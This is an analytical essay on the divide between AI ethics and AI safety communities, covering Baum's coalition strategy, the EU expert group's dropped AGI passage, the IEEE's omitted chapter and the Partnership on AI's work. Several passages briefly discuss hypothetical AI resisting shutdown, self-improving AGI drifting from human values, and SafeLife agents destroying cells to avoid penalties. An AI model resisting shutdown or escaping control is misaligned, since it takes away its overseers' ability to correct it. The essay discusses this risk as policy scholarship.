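- Policy: use present-day issues to teach legal scholars about the technology and to bring AI experts into government, where they would also be available if more serious risks appeared.

The regrouping does not account for profit. A company that builds AI to make money is not pursuing intellectual merit, but it can easily describe itself as serving society. Baum also favoured rules general enough to outlast changes in technology, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Northpointe could have claimed to be following this rule when it sold COMPAS.

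Baum's most debatable advice was that it will often help to emphasise near-term AI. Near-term issues are easier to "sell" because researchers and officials already care about them and they do not depend on any speculative technology. Baum expected people concerned about the long term to benefit later in two ways. If norms adopted for near-term AI lasted, people would apply them to advanced AI when it arrived. Some people recruited through near-term issues would also start to reflect on ethics and come to care about future generations, as many futurists had.

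This is honest coalition-building rather than recruitment under a false description, because Baum published the strategy and his rewritten passage openly names the existential threat. Discrimination is also a real problem, so nobody who joins an effort against it has been tricked into doing something worthless. A campaigner who cares about both problems can honestly start with the one her audience understands.

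Baum wrote that the futurists' ethical outlook makes the "merely near-term" seem trivial by comparison. He also found it ironic that the principle of human equality behind opposition to racism can lead them to set racism aside, because future people count equally and there could be far more of them. If someone with this outlook campaigned against biased sentencing mainly to recruit for another cause, her allies would be relying on a commitment she did not have. They would find out when money ran short and one of the two projects had to close. Had they known her reasons from the start, they could have asked for a guarantee, such as a separate budget. Baum did not advise anyone to hide a motive, but he did not make disclosure a condition either, so following his advice can lead to concealment.

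The regrouping also does not solve the problem of scarce resources. Baum accepted that societalists would continue to disagree about which effects deserve attention, and called this "normal ethical and political debate". He expected a larger societalist group to help everyone, since "a rising tide lifts all boats". That can happen if the field grows enough. Suppose 80 people work on everyday harms and 20 on existential risk. If the field doubles to 200 people and existential risk's share rises from 20% to 40%, the number working on everyday harms still rises from 80 to 120. But if the field stays at 100, the same change in shares reduces that number to 60.

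The Future of Life Institute argued in 2018 that there was little trade-off between the two, while the philosopher Luciano Floridi had called talk of an intelligence explosion "irresponsibly distracting" in 2015, as Simeone (2021) recounts in *What is more urgent for AI research*. Critics can make this objection and still take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) does so, but argues that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. Whether Baum or his critics are right depends on whether total money and attention grow, which can't be settled by argument alone.

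### Early policy and later risk

In their two-page comment *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the issues themselves were connected, whatever people's motives. Both worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and ÓhÉigeartaigh was also executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that people worried about the long term should look at the present because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect how advanced AI turns out. People working on present problems, in turn, could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. In a passage that Simeone quotes, they added that "the medium to long term has a way of becoming the present", and may do so suddenly if progress depends on tipping points.

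Early policy on everyday harms might also help with catastrophic ones. If a government required outside experts to test every courtroom risk score for bias, for example, it would need to train auditors, give them legal access to company software, and set penalties for companies that refused. If a far more dangerous system appeared ten years later, the government would already have people with the authority to inspect it. In the meantime, people who cared only about biased sentencing would have got the testing they wanted.

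Bad outcomes could also last. The Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. A harm that started small would then become a long-term problem, even without superintelligence.

However, almost any two areas of policy are connected, and a connection does not show how strong the effect is or whether it is good. The hypothetical auditors would know how to compare error rates between groups, which is little help in finding out whether a system is deceiving its operators. A law that defined AI risk as unfair decisions about individuals could also set the wrong precedent, because officials might then have no power over a system that endangered everyone equally. Some problems also have no present-day version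 to practise on. COMPAS could not resist shutdown, so regulating it would not teach anyone how to control a machine that could. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh give a good reason to look for policies with lasting benefits, but those benefits still have to be shown for each policy.

One response was to concentrate on the medium term. The Cambridge essay points out that near-term work tends to react to scandals, while worries about human-level AI are too abstract to guide decisions today. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and it is often too late to change them once they are clear. The essay recommends studying the next five to 15 years, when effects might be foreseeable but not yet entrenched. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, likewise suggested that the medium term could matter to both factions.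 This gives the two groups something to study together, but it partly replaces their original concerns, since research on AI in 2030 may help neither a defendant in 2020 nor anyone trying to control a superintelligence.

### Four differences under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were causing some of the trouble. Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Whittlestone at the same Cambridge centre as Cave. They found that writers used them inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. One guide defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

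They separated four dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree. Applied to a biased risk score like COMPAS and to the loss of control over advanced AI, the dimensions look like this:

| Dimension | Biased risk score | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Very simple: a questionnaire and a formula | Much more advanced than any system of 2020, though people disagree about how much |
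| Impacts: are the effects immediate or far off? | Immediate for the defendant, but possibly lasting for generations if courts keep using such scores | At an unknown later date, and permanent in the worst case |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Fairly well: journalists counted the errors, though experts dispute which kind of fairness matters | Poorly: the case rests mostly on argument, with some evidence from simpler systems |
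| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Serious for each person and widespread, but far short of extinction | Up to human extinction |

The old labels mislead most in the second row. Bias is called "near-term" because it is happening now, but its effects may last a long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and even irreversible effects on inequality. They argued that the research community may neglect such questions because one camp focuses on more advanced AI and the other on shorter time horizons. Their own scheme blurs the distinction somewhat, because it first lists when an issue arises and how long its consequences last separately, but then combines both under "impacts". The harms from a biased score and from loss of control could both last a long time, but those from loss of control would start later and might last forever.

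In the other three rows the two harms remain far apart, so clearer language removes some confusion but also makes the remaining disagreement easier to see. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged this and thought a tension between certainty and extremity was perhaps a central cause of the divide, since the largest possible harms are often the least well understood. ProPublica could compare risk scores with later arrests, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past extinctions, so people must rely on theory, experiments with weaker systems and expert opinion. A funder who wants measured harm before spending money will fund work on bias, while one who multiplies a small probability by a vast loss may fund work on loss of control.

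Moral disagreements add to this. Some people believe that we owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or that the worst-off come first. They might choose to work on injustice even if they accepted a high estimate of existential risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to say which dimension they meant, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and find out why others had different ones. This is good advice for a conversation between the two groups, but a weaker argument for a joint organisation, because colleagues who followed it might discover that they ought to work separately.

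### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that people could cooperate even if these disagreements never went away, through what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how judges with different philosophies decide cases together. Three judges can agree that a newspaper should win a lawsuit, and on a modest rule for similar cases, even if one values free speech for the sake of democracy, another values it for the sake of individual liberty, and the third is following precedent. If they had to settle the purpose of free speech first, they might never decide the case.

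Stix and Maas compared Sunstein's agreements to John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral or religious doctrines come to support the same principles of justice. Sunstein's agreements can be less ambitious, since people may agree only on what to do in a particular case. Stix and Maas gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible. They thought the method suited situations in which people faced urgent practical problems but could not resolve their disagreements soon.

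Some proponents of treating the two kinds of harm together proposed four areas of AI policy for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on tools that track or manipulate citizens. People can support the same limits on these tools for different reasons. One supporter may want to protect people's privacy and political independence now, while another may fear that a future government could use the tools to fix its own values in place indefinitely.

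Stix and Maas also argued from history that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists united against missile defences helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, while a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 reduced that field's debate to a caricature. Their third case was the 1975 conference on genetic engineering. They offered these as illustrations, and three chosen cases can't show that unity was the cause. The missile scientists also had a single, definite policy to oppose, which makes it easier to unite.

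To their credit, Stix and Maas described how such agreements fail:

- They can be brittle. Because the parties have not discussed their reasons, they may not know when the agreement will stop suiting one of them.
- They are a stopgap. A quick agreement on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one.
- They can be too vague. If the parties agree only that developers should act responsibly, they have settled nothing about what developers must do.

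An agreement about publishing research could be brittle. Suppose both groups support a review before a company releases a powerful language model. One wants to prevent disinformation and discrimination, and the other worries about the open development of dangerous AI. The company then offers to keep the model entirely secret. This may satisfy the second group, but outside researchers can no longer check the model for bias. The original agreement doesn't help the groups decide whether to accept the offer, because they never specified what the review was for.

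The documents from 2016 and 2017 more often fail by being too vague. The Asilomar principles, for example, call for a response in proportion to the expected impact. Stix and Maas called this kind of result a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it discourages debate about principles without producing a policy. Their example of something definite enough was a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

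A vague agreement can also help people who don't want to change anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a form of coexistence in which the two communities share conferences and committees but avoid hard questions about how their aims conflict. They grant that this helps build broad coalitions, but warn that it creates an appearance of unity and lets people mention the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while their own priorities stay the same. A donor who reads that an institute works on "beneficial AI" can't tell whether the money will pay for a study of biased sentencing or of superintelligence.

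Stix and Maas's approach avoids this only when the parties name a specific action and are open about their separate reasons for supporting it. It also works better for laws than for budgets. Two groups can both support a treaty on autonomous weapons without giving anything up, but an institute with one vacancy has to choose between a discrimination lawyer and a researcher on the control problem.

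## Why did superintelligence disappear from some final texts?

When everyone has to sign the whole of a shared text, the group can be forced to choose between topics, as it would with a limited budget. Two large groups, one advising the European Commission and the other run by the IEEE, published drafts that covered both everyday harms and AI far more capable than people. The final versions, both published in 2019, kept the material on privacy and discrimination but dropped most or all of the material on advanced AI.

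### The Commission's experts and their December draft

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, giving 52 people from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations nine months to write non-binding ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 18 December 2018, mostly concerns AI already in use, with requirements on privacy, non-discrimination and human oversight. But it also lists five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

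In the short passage on longer-term concerns, they wrote that such scenarios were speculative and might have a very low probability, but that the harm could in some cases be very high. They gave three examples and explained the danger of each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness: systems with subjective experience could suffer on a large scale, and people might have to grant them rights.
- Artificial moral agents: systems that reach their own moral judgments and act on them could undermine human responsibility and self-determination.
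- AGI that improves itself without supervision: the system might stop sharing human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nothing guarantees that a goal survives repeated redesign.

The members recommended keeping these possibilities in view and funding research to reduce the uncertainty. This reasoning is close to that of Asilomar's principle 21. The draft is slightly inconsistent about how likely such events are. According to the main text, the probability may be very low, but according to a footnote, science cannot compute the chance of a "black swan", a very rare event with a huge impact.

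Readers also had to accept three ideas at once to agree with the passage. Someone could believe that a self-improving system might escape control and still find suffering machines fanciful. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and the passage's best-known defender, cared about both. Earlier in 2018 he had written a chapter for a European Parliament report that covered unemployment, autonomous weapons and machines able to suffer, according to Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's blog.

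In a note above the five concerns, the group told readers that its members had not agreed on how worrying any of them were. It added a further note to the longer-term passage, calling it "highly controversial" and asking the public for advice.

### From a passage to a footnote

The public was just as divided. More than 500 people and organisations commented over six weeks, and their comments contradicted each other most blatantly on AGI, according to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, recalled that the members discussed no point as much as AGI and artificial moral agents, which they debated until the last hour of their last meeting, in March 2019.

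The group presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April. It still briefly discusses longer-term concerns and recommends assessing them regularly, but that passage no longer gives examples. AGI, artificial consciousness and moral agents appear only in a footnote, which notes that some people consider them long-term concerns and many others consider them unrealistic. The explanations of how each could go wrong are gone. The footnote does mention superintelligence, a word the December passage did not use.

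This outcome closely follows the division Smuha described. Members widely accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks. Everyone could therefore sign a sentence about unspecified long-term concerns, but a company that wanted to follow it would not know what to assess.

Häggström reported in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that forecasts of when AI would be powerful enough to decide humanity's future had shortened from decades to often less than ten years. Progress since then has made calling AGI "unrealistic" look like a bad misjudgment, though it hasn't settled whether machines can be conscious.

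### Who wanted it out?

The most specific account of what happened is *No red lines*, a German article by the journalists Klöver and Fanta that AlgorithmWatch published in English. They reported that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the longer-term concerns stayed in the document. They also wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from the footnote, but some sentences also remain.

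Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members, but relied most on Metzinger, who had lost the argument. They gave no source for the threat and quoted neither Dignum nor Floridi. The threat is therefore an allegation from one side, though a believable one. Floridi had already objected to talk of an intelligence explosion in 2015. He also had influence, because the draft took one of its five principles, "explicability", from a paper he had led. His resignation would have been awkward for a group building on his work. The evidence about Dignum is thinner. She debated Häggström on AI takeover in October 2023, and he used the debate as his example of weak arguments against existential risk. His account suggests that she disagreed with him on the substance, but he was her opponent and wrote five years after the guidelines.

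Smuha did not mention a threat, but she reported that every member signed the guidelines and that none used the right to publish a dissenting opinion. If Dignum and Floridi did threaten to leave, they later signed a text that still had a passage on longer-term concerns. The threat would then have led to a compromise rather than the complete deletion that Klöver and Fanta described.

Häggström, by his own account, commented on the draft in January and helped Metzinger prepare some text towards the end of the group's work, though he was not a member. None of that text got into the final version. Häggström wrote the day after publication that he shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he didn't specify which passages they had worked on or blame any member by name. His post is good evidence that Metzinger was still trying to change the guidelines at a late stage, but it doesn't confirm the threat.

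### The red lines were a separate fight

Klöver and Fanta's article is better known for another complaint, which is easy to confuse with this one. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops they proposed research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and covert AI systems. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document.

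There is reasonable evidence that industry was responsible for this. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as representatives of companies or their lobbying associations, and only four as experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, also blamed industry and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Pachl and Metzinger both criticised the outcome, but they came from different organisations and had different interests in it.

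However, Metzinger exaggerated when he told the journalists that no non-negotiable principles remained. Smuha quotes passages from the final text under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and an AI system should not go ahead in its current form if its developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. These are still limits, although they are vaguer than a ban on citizen scoring and a company would decide for itself whether a trade-off was acceptable.

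None of the four proposed red lines concerned superintelligence, and the two people said to have opposed the longer-term passage were academics. Smuha wrote that disagreements on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow stakeholder groups. Her account calls for some caution because she was defending a process she had helped to run, but her claim was specific and 52 people were in a position to contradict it. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board. His objection to talk of an intelligence explosion was already four years old by then, so his connection to Google is unlikely to explain it.

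Companies also had less to gain from deleting the longer-term passage. A company that sells facial recognition has a clear reason to oppose a rule against it, while a request to think about self-improving AGI would have had almost no effect on its business in 2019. If the distraction claim is right, such a company might even have preferred to talk about AGI. But Pachl said that industry members tried to play down the risks of AI in general, so some may have disliked any alarming passage.

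Metzinger himself did not distinguish between the two losses. In an opinion article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but the best in the world on the subject. He also complained, in a passage that Häggström quotes, that the real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Because he accuses industry in the same article of using ethical debate to delay regulation, readers could easily conclude that industry had removed all of this material, but nobody has produced evidence that it removed the longer-term concerns.

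### Disbelief, and a rule that gave it force

A simpler explanation is that many people in the debate did not believe AGI or conscious machines were realistic. The best evidence is the footnote in which the group reported this disbelief. Some experts had been expressing it in Brussels for a while. At a European Parliament seminar in October 2017, the computer scientist Peter Bentley said that superhumanly intelligent AI "is not going to emerge" and that it was irrational even to imagine it.

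The Parliament nevertheless published Bentley's views alongside those of people who disagreed with him. Its seminar report has four chapters, by Bentley, Metzinger, Häggström and Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute. Häggström thought Bentley's chapter was abysmally bad and wrote a long post attacking it, but neither had to sign the other's text. The IEEE's separate chapters of 2016 had worked similarly.

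Under their rules, the Commission's experts had to adopt a joint text by consensus, voting only if they could not agree. Smuha rightly argued that this stopped any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others, but such a rule also makes it much easier to block a passage than to add one. Suppose that 30 of the 52 members want a passage on AGI, 17 don't care, and five would refuse to sign a document that contains it. The passage would survive a vote. If the group wants consensus, the 30 have to decide whether a few sentences are worth five public dissents, and they may well settle for a footnote.

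A change unrelated to AGI supports this explanation. The draft listed five ethical principles, starting with beneficence, or doing good, but the final version has four and omits beneficence. Smuha named both beneficence and AGI among the most controversial points in the discussions. Beneficence does not sound like science fiction, so a proposal evidently did not have to seem far-fetched to be dropped.

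Still, disagreement alone can't explain why AGI ended up in a footnote. In December the members had not agreed about tracking people, covert AI systems or autonomous weapons either, yet all three remained in the main text of the final version as concerns. A member could argue that facial recognition was less of a problem than Metzinger thought, but could not call it unrealistic. Most likely, enough members thought AGI was unrealistic, and because the group sought consensus, they could keep it out of the main text.

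The deadline probably made a smaller difference. The group had nine months to draft the guidelines while also preparing a second report on policy and investment. Smuha compared the group with another Commission group that had the same nine months but only nine members. With more time, the experts might have found clearer wording than a promise to assess unnamed concerns. It is less likely that they would have agreed on whether AGI was possible, since AI researchers had been arguing about that for years.

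Members may also have feared for the group's reputation. The Commission wanted Europe to lead the international debate on AI ethics, and the guidelines would have no effect unless companies chose to adopt them, so a page about conscious machines might have looked like a liability. In his 2024 essay, Häggström speculated about a similar motive among AI ethicists in general. Many begin their talks by dismissing scenarios from the *Terminator* films, and he thought they might have started doing this to appear rational, then come to believe it through repetition. The reputational explanation is hard to test, because anyone who finds superintelligence absurd will also expect a document about it to look absurd. The clearest evidence would be a member admitting that they took AGI seriously in private but opposed mentioning it in public, and no member is known to have done so.

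### Three chapters missing from the IEEE's edition

The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* had included a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence since 2016. The First Edition of 2019, meant to be the finished work after two drafts, has eleven chapters on subjects such as personal data, law and sustainable development, but none on AGI. The organisers gave the reason in the acknowledgements, where they thanked three committees whose chapters they could not include "for timing reasons". One was the AGI committee, still led by Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah. The other two had written about autonomous weapons and extended reality (virtual and augmented worlds).

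The best reason to believe the official explanation is that the IEEE also left out virtual reality and autonomous weapons. In 2017 it had grouped these two subjects and superintelligence with machines that simulate emotion, but only the chapter on emotion appeared in 2019. Someone who considered superintelligence a fantasy would have had no reason to cut the other two, since virtual reality headsets were already on sale and the Commission's experts had noted in their draft that countries and companies were developing autonomous weapons. An ordinary delay could account for all three omissions.

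"Timing" is vague, though, and might cover other reasons. The AGI committee had already had a text for more than two years, so the delay must have come in revising it or getting it approved. According to the acknowledgements, the chapters still had to complete a review and be accepted by the IEEE. An outsider couldn't tell whether a chapter was late because reviewers disliked it and took a long time over it or because the committee missed its deadline.

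The initiative's leadership is some evidence against the suspicion that the organisers dropped the chapter to distance themselves from superintelligence. Mallah sat on the executive committee and could have objected to any attempt to suppress his chapter. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the vice-chair, had signed the Asilomar principles. Dignum was also on the executive committee, but nothing connects her with the decision, and hostility to superintelligence would not explain the loss of a chapter on virtual worlds. The organisers also printed the AGI committee's full title, including "Artificial Superintelligence", twice in the acknowledgements, which an organisation avoiding the subject would be unlikely to do.

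The comments that open the IEEE's collection of responses to the 2017 version also show no sign of public opposition to the chapter. The closest is the complaint about images of robots taking over, which was about illustrations and tone. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, wanted independent checks on the industry because self-regulation had already failed in banking and carmaking. Emil Vlad, an engineer, sent 18 detailed points and warned that people might be unable to understand the most advanced systems even if their designers disclosed everything. None of this gave the IEEE a reason to remove the chapter. But the comments are weak evidence of why it was removed, since the organisers could have lost interest in AGI without public prompting.

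Interest in AGI does seem to have declined somewhat, since the topic was already marginal in the 2017 version. Editors short of time can more easily publish without a marginal chapter than without the one on law, which takes up about 70 pages of the First Edition. The AGI chapter's low standing plausibly made it easier to leave out when the deadline arrived, though no document or participant confirms this.

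The IEEE left open the possibility of publishing the three chapters later, either in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere. It is unclear whether the revised AGI chapter was ever published, and the 2017 text may be the last public version.

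## What did organisations with a combined remit work on?

Unlike experts who sign a joint text and then return to their own work, an organisation with staff has to keep choosing projects. The Partnership on AI is the best case to examine, because its members included institutes concerned with human extinction, civil rights groups and the companies building AI. It also published a list of what it produced, so readers can compare its remit with its work.

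### Five companies and 98 partners

In September 2016 the New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reported that researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company had been meeting to plan an industry group. It said they were discussing "more tangible issues" such as jobs, transport and warfare rather than the existential threat from AI, which it associated with science fiction. People in the industry also worried that regulators would step in, and wanted a body through which companies could police themselves.

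The companies announced the Partnership on 28 September. They took five of the ten board seats, promised the rest to academics and nonprofits, and said the group did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the Partnership was partly meant to calm the public. He called the fear of losing jobs rational, and the fear of robots ruling the earth irrational or at least premature.

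The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, presented the launch as a safety effort in Conn (2016), *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Bostrom endorsed the initiative, calling it "encouraging". Its first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Horvitz, one of the founders, had organised a study around 2009 in which AI researchers assessed the likelihood of superintelligence, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

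Apple soon joined the founding companies of the Partnership on AI, and in 2017 the board had six members from nonprofits and six from industry. When the research institute Data & Society announced that it was joining, it listed the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch among the members, along with OpenAI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In its 2020 annual report, the Partnership counted 98 partners: 52 nonprofits, 26 academic bodies, 17 companies and three media organisations.

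By a rough count, six of the 98 partners had very advanced AI among their main subjects. They were the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind. Far more worked on civil liberties, the media, development or consumer technology.

### Seven pillars and three working groups

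The Partnership organised its work under seven "thematic pillars":

- safety-critical AI
- fair, transparent and accountable AI
- AI, labour and the economy
- collaborations between people and AI systems
- social and societal influences of AI
- AI and social good
- special initiatives.

The last was a catch-all, and it was gone by April 2018, when the executive director listed only six pillars for Congress. None of the seven was about AGI or catastrophic harm. They would have fitted most naturally under the safety pillar, but the Partnership on AI's *About Us* gives healthcare and transport as its examples. The same page includes "containment" in a long list of subjects for best practice. AI safety researchers used that word for keeping a powerful system confined, though it could also mean ordinary computer security.

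Three of the pillars got working groups first, each co-chaired by one person from a company and one from a nonprofit or university, according to the Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*. Elonnai Hickok of India's Centre for Internet and Society and Michael Chui of the consultancy McKinsey led the group on labour. Edward Felten of Princeton and Verity Harding of DeepMind led the group on fairness, transparency and accountability. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft led the group on safety. DeepMind was trying to build AGI, but its representative co-chaired the fairness group, while the safety group had a co-chair from a digital rights organisation.

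*Safety-Critical AI*, the charter of the Partnership on AI's safety group, opens with the question of how to ensure that AI technologies are safe. The members called this an "urgent short-term question" in medicine, transport, engineering and computer security. They also called it "a pressing longer-term question", because people would need "social and technical foundations" for safety as the technology became more capable.

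This is a mild version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that weak and strong systems share the same faults. The charter describes one problem across two periods and does not suggest that the later failures might be much worse. It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI, so each member could decide what the longer-term danger was, as the signers of the 2015 open letter had done.

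In its charter, the group added to the technical argument by treating safety as partly a political question. Its members asked who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, and how users and regulators should influence that choice. AI ethics researchers were asking the same about fairness. The group planned to study attacks on deployed systems, find ways to measure safety, and create datasets, benchmarks and contests, all of which it could do with existing AI.

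The Partnership did not mention the longer-term question when it described itself to politicians. In Lyons (2018), *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that AI raised questions about jobs, bias and privacy. The eight tenets attached to her testimony commit members to technology that is robust and "operates within secure constraints", but they do not address the control problem more directly than that.

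### Fourteen of 17 outputs

The Partnership on AI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives* lists 16 papers, reports and projects. The list is undated and leaves out the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in November 2020. Adding the database brings the total to 17.

The table sorts the Partnership's outputs by how its own pages describe them. An output counts as "everyday" if it concerns systems that people already build or use and its description doesn't mention longer-term or very large-scale risks. It counts as "catastrophic" if it is mainly about very large-scale harm or about controlling AI far more capable than today's. It counts as "both" if its description connects a present problem with longer-term risks, or with dangers comparable to epidemics or nuclear weapons. It counts as "neither" if it isn't about harm from AI.

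| Category | Number | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 14 | Report on criminal risk assessment; ABOUT ML; AI Incident Database; labour case studies; framework for workers' well-being; AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative; demographic data and bias; legal definitions of fairness; guide to facial recognition; explainable machine learning; media integrity committee; human-AI collaboration framework; review of research on trust; Closing Gaps in Responsible AI |
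| Both | 2 | SafeLife; Publication Norms for Responsible AI |
| Catastrophic | 0 | None |
| Neither | 1 | Recommendations on visas for AI researchers |

The count is crude because it gives a literature review the same weight as a project lasting several years. The rule for the "both" category is also broad. If an output had to name extinction or AGI, neither SafeLife nor the publication project would clearly qualify. A longer list would probably shift the result further towards everyday harms, because the 2020 annual report describes more work on doctored video and racial bias in prisons.

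### Bail hearings, documentation and a list of failures

The Partnership's first research report, in April 2019, was about risk scores like COMPAS. Congress had just passed a law that relied on such tools, and California had passed one that would replace cash bail with them. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, said in VentureBeat's *Algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings* that the staff chose criminal justice because decisions in that field affect people's liberty. The report sets ten minimum requirements for the tools, and Xiang said no available tool met them.

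Between 30 and 40 partner organisations helped to draft and edit the report. Some believed that nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data, while others thought an algorithm might do better than a biased judge. Peter Eckersley recalls on his homepage that the group never agreed on whether using such systems could be appropriate in future, but did agree on the requirements. This closely resembles the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas later recommended, and the result was specific enough for a legislator to use. However, the report named no companies and did not assess any particular jurisdiction.

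A year later, in April 2020, the Partnership published a paper arguing more bluntly that officials should not use a risk score called PATTERN at all when deciding which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The US attorney general, William Barr, had told officials in March to consider the score in these decisions. An earlier version of PATTERN had put 30 percent of white men in the lowest risk category but only 7 percent of black men.

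ABOUT ML, a multi-year project on transparency, aimed to make it normal for companies to document how they built a machine learning system and what it is for. The labour group published *What are AI's Real-World Impacts on Labor and the Economy?* (2019), a set of case studies from three industries. The researchers started by interviewing managers, which is a convenient way to learn about productivity but a doubtful way to learn how workers fared.

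The AI Incident Database came closest to applying a method from safety engineering to everyday harms. Aviation authorities have long kept records of accidents so that others can avoid repeating them, but AI had no equivalent. The database opened with more than 1,000 reports. Incident 72 concerns a man whom police reportedly arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Someone about to launch a translation service could search for such cases first. The database's developer described its contents as "real world harms" (McGregor (2020), *AI Incident Database*). The Partnership ran it as part of its safety programme and intended it to cover failures of both safety and fairness. The table lists it under everyday harms because a record of past incidents cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened.

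### Two projects that concerned both

SafeLife tests whether an AI agent can finish a task without causing side effects (Wainwright and Eckersley, *Introducing SafeLife*, 2019). Avoiding side effects was one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed.

The test takes place in a version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. Wainwright and Eckersley added a player that can move and create or destroy cells. It earns points by building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and it should leave green and yellow cells alone.

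Agents that learned only to earn points caused damage. One destroyed green patterns to make room for its own, and another disrupted everything because that was the easiest way to remove red cells. The researchers then tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards where nothing changed by itself, an agent with the penalty removed most of the red cells and spared the green ones, though it worked much more slowly. An agent that had to build patterns became so cautious under the penalty that it wandered about without finishing.

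The penalty backfired on boards that changed by themselves. The agent lost points whenever a yellow pattern grew, even though it had not caused the growth, so it destroyed the cells that produced the pattern before turning to its task. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected a crude penalty to fail and used it to show why the problem is hard. The result also makes the link between weak and strong systems more concrete, because an agent with a reason to prevent change will interfere with whatever causes it. In this game the agent interfered with a few coloured squares, but outside the game it could interfere with people.

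When the Partnership opened a public leaderboard for SafeLife in October 2020, Wainwright (2020) wrote in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* that side effects had "both short and long-term implications". This is the best support for coding SafeLife as both, but it is thin, since nobody knows how far lessons from a grid world carry over to a household robot, let alone a superintelligence.

The other project began with OpenAI's decision in early 2019 to publish a paper on its language model GPT-2 without releasing the trained model. In March the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests played the review board of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish breakthroughs such as software that generates video or finds security holes. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019), in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, reported a survey of 20 researchers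 afterwards. One group wanted openness in almost all cases, another wanted a review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. They did agree that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

The project that followed drew examples from more dangerous fields. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* discusses the Manhattan Project and a 2018 paper on making horsepox, which microbiologists feared would help someone recreate smallpox. It also covers a researcher who overlooks how a project could harm vulnerable communities, and a company that uses "responsible publication" as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

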